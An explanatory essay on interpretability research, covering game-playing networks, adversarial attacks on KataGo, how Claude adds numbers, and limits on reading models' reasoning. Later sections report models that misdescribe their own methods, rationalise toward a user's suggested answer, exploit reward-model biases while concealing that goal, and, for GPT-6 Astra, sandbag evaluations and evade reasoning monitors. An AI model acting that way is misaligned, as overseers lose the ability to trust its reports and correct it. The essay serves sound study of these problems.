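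The tables also show why the third step of the argument needs a qualification. Their contents are enormous, but one sentence can describe how a program uses them. A Go network might likewise recognise local shapes, look up the value of each and add the values up. A person could learn that procedure in a minute, even if the list had millions of shapes. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something similar in brains, which they suggest dividing into compact principles and a mass of incompressible data. A network that relies on an incompressible store of patterns can't be described both completely and compactly, but the way it uses the store may still have a compact description. In the Sokoban network, researchers could briefly state the planning procedure they found, although they could not label every channel.

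### One procedure or many rules of thumb

Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to continue lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it a board or the rules. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in the 2022 paper *Emergent World Representations* that, after training on randomly generated games, the model almost always named a legal next move.

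Li and colleagues trained probes that could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. They then changed the activations to represent a disc as the other colour, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model used its internal board to predict moves. Karvonen later found the same for a model trained on chess moves. Li and colleagues had needed fairly complicated probes, but in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that simple ones worked if they were trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

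These findings suggested a simple procedure in which the model works out the board and then applies the rule for legal moves, but they did not show how it works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by a group that included Karvonen, reported that the model seemed to rely on many narrow rules. For example, one unit might respond only when a player has just moved to a particular square and certain squares beside it are occupied, and then mark a few discs as having changed colour. Such rules overlap, and together they usually get the board right. A programmer would instead write one rule for all squares: go outwards in each direction until you reach a disc of your own colour, and turn over the discs in between.

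Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal, not which are good, so it is little evidence about strategy. It does show that a model can have an orderly internal representation of the board and still compute it in a very disorderly way. A researcher who had found only that representation could easily have expected the model to have a much shorter description than it seems to have.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2025). They studied several language models on short sums and traced much of the computation to a small share of the units. Each unit responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and made the matching answers more likely. For 46 + 37, one group of units might favour answers in the eighties and another answers ending in 3, and only 83 fits both. When they switched off the units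 for one pattern, the models did worse on the sums that fitted it.

A collection of heuristics is very different from the procedure of adding angles found in networks trained only on modular addition, but the line between the two isn't sharp. In those networks, too, each unit only narrows down the answer. McCracken and colleagues could describe all the units together because the units follow a common pattern, a wave with some frequency. A million heuristics that share a pattern may therefore have a shorter description than a thousand unrelated ones. Nobody has yet settled which case is closer to how a strong Go network judges a position.

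### Rules that people can read

Some researchers avoid this problem by producing readable rules from the start. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) turned seven patterns that an earlier system had learned into rules that suggest moves. One rule suggests moves that leave a piece attacking both the enemy king and another piece. The researchers applied the rules to 325,830 positions from online games and used Stockfish to measure how much worse the suggested moves were than the best ones.

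All seven rules did worse than random legal moves, with errors between 339 and 748 compared with 328. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which adds up the errors of up to three suggestions, while the random player produced one move. The rules are also crude, and the one for attacking two pieces, as Krishnan and Martens word it, doesn't require that the attacking piece be safe from capture. When the researchers instead evaluated the moves with a beginner-level version of Maia, a program trained to play like people, five of the seven rules did better than random moves. Krishnan and Martens concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

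Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, had a program discover the rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. On 100 further positions, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the rules or play better after reading them. The paper also describes learning complete short programs for a robot in a small grid world. The best program for climbing stairs got the maximum score of 1.1, but the best one for cleaning a house scored only 0.23 on the same scale.

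Neither chess project tried to extract the strategy of a strong player, so the weakness of these rules is not evidence that strong play has no short description. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes a closer attempt. In its method, BinProp, a language model proposes a rule that is either true or false of any position and writes it as a short program. The researchers run the program on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps rules with a gap of more than one point, unless they overlap too much with a better rule. Eight language models made 100 attempts each and together produced 192 rules.

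Press and Golubev then tested whether the rules could explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another in 100 positions from master games. A good rule should be true of positions that follow from the better move and false of positions that follow from the worse one. It should also be false if the player starts with the better move but later loses the advantage through poor play. A rule's score is the lowest of its success rates on these three groups. If it is right about seven of eight positions in the first group, six of eight in the second and two of eight in the third, it scores 25%.

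The third group is used to rule out explanations that only describe the board. In one position, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups perfectly but was just as true after a later mistake. Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, averaged 3.1% when the researchers simply asked it for rules and 29.6% with BinProp, which was the best result for chess. The best result for Go was 31.4%. Some of the rules are also easier to read than to understand, such as one that counts material only on the squares between c3 and f6.

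For a single position, a short rule may do much better. Press and Golubev pooled the rules that BinProp had selected with all eight language models, at most 24 per position, and kept only the one that scored best in each position. The average rose to 66%. This figure is too optimistic because they chose the rules using the test results. But the result fits Lillicrap and Kording's picture of Go, in which many rules each matter in some positions and no small set covers them all. It also suggests that individual positions can be explained briefly even when the whole strategy can't.

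Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those the language models gave when asked directly, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the result is consistent with no preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The players chose only which explanation they found better, and Press and Golubev did not test whether the explanations helped them play. They also do not claim that the rules reproduce the engine's own reasoning.

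### Explaining one position at a time

Cui and colleagues did test play. They quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks that people can still disagree with a chess engine but have "lost the ability to explain why". Their method describes what Stockfish would do in one puzzle instead of in the whole game. Even for one puzzle, a complete description has to cover 1,225 lines of play if the opponent moves twice and has 35 choices each time. So they keep only the opponent's three best replies at each turn, which leaves nine lines, and have a language model describe these in words.

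Thirty students solved chess puzzles with no help, with a solution from a chess book, or with a description by OpenAI's language model o3. Stockfish evaluated the final position, and the researchers converted its evaluation into a chance of winning. In one version of the test, the opponent always made the best reply. In a harder version, the researchers tried up to three replies at each turn and continued with the one the student answered worst.

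| Help | Best reply only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Solution from a book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Description by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

With o3's description, students closed more than half of the gap between unaided and perfect play in the easier test, but only about a quarter in the harder one. Results varied a lot between students, so the small differences between the two kinds of help may not mean much. The descriptions seem to have conveyed the main line well and the exceptions less well.

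Knowing which concepts matter in a position is very different from knowing what to do, as a separate test with o3 as the player showed. A list of relevant concepts, such as "fork", made no useful difference, with o3 scoring 0.611 with the list and 0.622 without it. A description of Stockfish's strategy raised the score to 0.813, and to 0.851 after o3 had revised the description. Perfect play would score 0.877.

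The first step of Lillicrap and Kording's argument is too strong if it means that people understand nothing without a compact description of the whole strategy. A student who can follow a plan for one puzzle, and adjust it when the opponent plays differently, understands that part of the strategy. But the student can't use the plan to anticipate a position that nobody has thought to ask about.

### A weakness that nobody had noticed

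KataGo plays Go better than any person, and professionals have used it for analysis since its release in 2019. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Judging whether a group can escape capture is a basic skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo could badly misjudge this when the group formed a ring.

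The researchers did not know beforehand what the weakness would be. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, by a method much like KataGo's own, with three differences. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required access to the network's outputs but not its weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

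The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass when the scoring rules gave the adversary more points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained another adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and that estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

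The new adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

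A complete description of KataGo's play may be impossibly long, but one sentence about ring-shaped groups would have been enough to warn its users of this weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before their work, though strong players had used KataGo for years. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people later beat several other strong Go programs the same way.

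Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations stayed similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. This shows roughly where the network treats complete and broken rings differently, but not what it calculates there.

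KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that the method fails on larger groups. As an illustration, each stone might pass its neighbours a running count of the empty points next to the group. This could work well along a line of stones, but in a ring the count would return to its starting point and might include the same points twice. Nobody has shown that KataGo counts this way.

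Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation and three possible repairs. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against that defender. For the third, they trained a Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. They tested each repaired program against new adversaries trained against it.

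| Repair | New adversary's method | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Offering KataGo a bad trade of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
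| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on the practice positions stopped the original adversary from winning. The nine rounds also made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. But the defenders seem to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning what the rings have in common. Tseng and colleagues say that people find the variations about equally easy to handle, whereas a program that had trained on many rings could still lose to a slightly different one.

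The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the cause of the weakness. It doesn't rule out a faulty local method, since a transformer could learn one too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent who punishes this mistake.

All of these repairs changed the training procedure, which Lillicrap and Kording consider the best basis for useful changes to a network. The repairs made attacks harder, but each time Tseng and colleagues had to train another adversary to find out what weakness remained. If they had had a description of how KataGo judges whether a group is safe, they could have worked out which shapes it would misjudge, even without a description of the rest of its play.

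## Language models and their accounts of their own methods

A chess network outputs only moves and forecasts, so nobody can ask it how it chose a move. A language model can answer such a question in words, and if its answers were accurate, engineers could find out how it solves a problem by asking.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, checked one such answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method many people learn at school, writing that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation and found that the model had used a different method (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

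### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers describe the calculation in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The model works along several paths at once. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which then activates one for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also describes a path of intermediate precision.

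The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and responds only if the total is high enough, say above zero. If a single feature could recognise a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, it would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the four inputs from these cases would add up to more than zero. The same four inputs make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals would also be above zero, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model can avoid this by first recognising particular pairs and then combining all the pairs that give the same result.

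This method resembles the overlapping heuristics for arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues found in other language models. Other work suggests that some models also use angles to add, as small networks trained on modular addition do, so language models may not all rely on the same method.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, which is 1959 + 1, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They don't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

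### How researchers traced the paths

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, whose units are called features, to imitate the model's ordinary layers. They trained it to minimize the squared error of the imitation plus a penalty for activity, so that only a few features would be active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and roughly a hundred are active at each word or part of a word.

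The best imitation of a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt (the text given to the model), the researchers keep the attention layers fixed at their values from the original run and add a correction at each layer so that the results match exactly. They can't interpret these corrections, but they can see how much of the calculation depends on them.

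With these parts fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later one. In an invented example, "near 92" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to the feature for 95, so it contributes 1. "Ends in 5" has an activation of 1.5 and a connection of 0.8, so it contributes 1.2. If the feature for 95 responds only when its input reaches 2, neither contribution is enough alone, but together they total 2.2.

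The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as lines between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program removes the least important parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the points and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones. To study addition, the researchers ran 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted which sums activated each feature.

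The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so the researchers tested the graph by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time in Claude itself. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. However, reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The experiments are better evidence that there are two paths than of exactly how each one produces its result.

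Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them "satisfying insight" for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Why the explanation was wrong

Claude's explanation was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. But in the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the ones digits produce a carry, whereas the model's estimate of the sum's size hardly changed when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path. They also traced the answer in the longer conversation that included the request for an explanation, and found the same features as before.

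Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights whenever it predicted the wrong number. Nothing in training requires the model's explanation to match its method. A model can therefore describe a correct way to do a sum and be wrong that it used that method.

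This doesn't harm a pupil who wants to learn addition, but it could mislead an engineer who wants to predict the model's mistakes. Somebody who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. A program that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit gets 85 only if its estimate is below 90, and it could just as easily get 105 if its estimate is above 100. The engineer would need to test different sums for each method.

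One false explanation shows that a plausible explanation and a correct answer are not enough to establish how a model reached the answer. Some of the model's other explanations may still be true.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer.

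Lindsey and colleagues found cases of both kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was 0.8, and the researchers found that it had reached this answer using features for the square root of 64. A harder problem required the cosine of 23,423. The model wrote as though it had calculated the cosine, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. They could not rule out that their method had missed one.

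In a third case, the user also said they had worked out the harder problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5 in the next step. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and the 5 in the problem. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer and presented the result as a step towards it.

They checked this by suggesting different answers. The model's reasoning on the cosine problem always ended at the suggested answer, but on the square-root problem it always found that the square root of 64 is 8. People can run this test without access to a model's weights. It can reveal that a suggestion influenced the answer, but not how. Even with the attribution graph, the researchers couldn't explain why the model used the suggestion, because their method doesn't trace why attention layers pick out particular words.

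A model's written answers can also omit something that influences all of them. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and it was reluctant to reveal its goal when people asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

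The researchers could therefore find something that the model's answers concealed, though it helped that they knew what kind of goal to look for.

### Models that learn noughts and crosses

Games offer another way to test written reasoning, because researchers can calculate the right moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play noughts and crosses: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion. Each model was given a position described in words and wrote some reasoning, then a move.

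Their training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Answers scored higher for legal moves, correct formatting and, in one version of the task, the best move, which Nagar and Tan had calculated by searching every game to the end.

Training helped a great deal. The original models chose the best move in 0.4% to 8% of positions when the researchers forced them to use the correct format, while the trained models did so in 27% to 76%. Some of this success is easier than it looks, because a random legal move is often right near the end of a game. The largest model's results show how much difference this makes:

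| Legal moves available | Random player | Trained model | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 76.0% | 83.1% | 29.7% |
| Five or more | 39.2% | 63.6% | 40.2% |

In the second row, the model improved on the random player by 24.4 percentage points, about 40% of the 60.8 points a perfect player would gain.

The model's performance depended heavily on how the researchers presented the board. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when they drew the board in typed characters instead of describing it in words. When they rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. It did no better on boards whose rotations and reflections had all been in its training than on boards that were new to it. A player with a general procedure for finding good moves would be less likely to have these problems.

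Nagar and Tan used probes to see what training had changed inside the models. They scored each probe from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Before training, the probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal already scored 1. Scores were lower for strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and for boards that are rotations of one another, but training barely changed those scores either.

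The prominence of the information did change. In one middle layer, activations for different stages of the game became much more distinct, while the difference between the two players' turns faded and then reappeared in later layers. Nagar and Tan found no similar change for strategic situations. They conclude that the models improved by making better use of information already in the prompt, not by developing higher-level concepts of the game.

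They then tested which layers determine the move. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the model's activations from the first board to the second. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference, although training had changed the activations most at a middle layer.

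The results are good evidence that these models didn't learn a reliable general procedure, but they don't show that the models learned no reasoning. Every fact needed for perfect play is in the prompt, so using the prompt better could involve reasoning. Knowing only whose turn it is and how full the board is wouldn't be enough to pick the best move so much more often than chance, so the models must have learned something about particular arrangements of pieces.

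The evidence has another gap because the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If the model worked out a threat while writing, the probes would have missed it. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this and limit their claims to small models, this game and this training method.

### Monitoring the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to catch the model before it does something harmful. The text can be useful for this even if it doesn't describe the computation accurately. If a model writes that it intends to delete a file, that is a useful warning even if its stated reason is false. But this kind of monitoring fails if the model can misbehave without writing anything suspicious.

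OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it (*Safety overview*, 2026). When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quotes a stronger description from the model's safety documentation: "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models."

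These results mostly concern what Astra can do when people tell it to hide something. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and infers that the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model is harder to use for hidden sabotage if it has to write out a long plan in order to follow it.

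A change in how companies build models could weaken this protection. Fortune (2026) describes concerns about OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more calculation before writing the next word. The experts quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models did most of their reasoning without writing it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry standard on keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

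OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models that don't depend on what the models write. One option is to read the models' activations, but this works only to the extent that researchers understand them.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

When Anthropic published the addition study in 2025, it wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that training a model is like growing a plant, in that people choose the conditions but don't design the details. He hoped for something like a medical scan that could detect a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He said he would bet strongly on researchers achieving this within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

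Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, they had found about 3% of them. Finding a concept also doesn't explain how the model uses it. Amodei worried most that AI would become extremely powerful before researchers could finish the work.

Others were more doubtful that the work could be finished. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, argued that the methods needed conceptual as well as practical improvements. Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular addition procedure, came to think that researchers were unlikely to reverse-engineer large models completely. By the end of 2025, his team at Google DeepMind had moved towards narrower problems where it could measure whether a method was useful.

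Research since then gives both sides some support. One well-studied example is how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku first activates features for Texas and then uses them to reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became Sacramento. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

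In both models, people had interpreted the graphs by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that this took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, whereas modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning. *ADAG* introduces a program that traces the calculation, groups the features and describes the groups. It tests the program on questions about state capitals, where researchers already knew roughly what it should find. The program will be more useful if it also works in cases where researchers don't know what to expect.

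*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a part of a language model that counts down to the end of a sentence. The researchers found it while studying how the model writes a sentence of a given length. It was more general than they expected, because the model also uses it in many other tasks, including some where the model has to infer the length from context. The model represents length and position in the same geometric form as Claude 3.5 Haiku. If large models reuse many of their mechanisms like this, researchers may have far fewer mechanisms to work out than there are tasks.

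Progress in explaining how language models do arithmetic, however, remains slow, even for sums they get right. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. Earlier researchers had found a small part of the model that is sufficient for the task, but had not worked out what each component does. To have a standard for judging AI agents' explanations, the new study's researchers had to label ten components by hand, using several kinds of intervention on 99 sums, all of which the model got right.

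The optimistic reading is that the obstacles are mostly a matter of labour, which AI can increasingly do. This fits the capitals and the countdown well, since in both cases researchers found steps that people could follow and that appeared in more than one model. The sceptical reading is that researchers have explained the parts that are easiest to explain. Lindsey and colleagues give some support for this too, saying that their most consistent finding was how complex the calculations are, even for simple prompts, and that they almost always had to leave some of the mechanism out of their descriptions.

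For now, the sceptical reading is safer when developers want to rule out a hidden goal. A partial method can prove that a model has such a goal by finding it, as happened in the experiment with the biased rewards. But if the method finds nothing, the goal may be in the part it doesn't cover. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their own method has this limit, and say that finding no problems should make people only slightly more confident that a model is safe.
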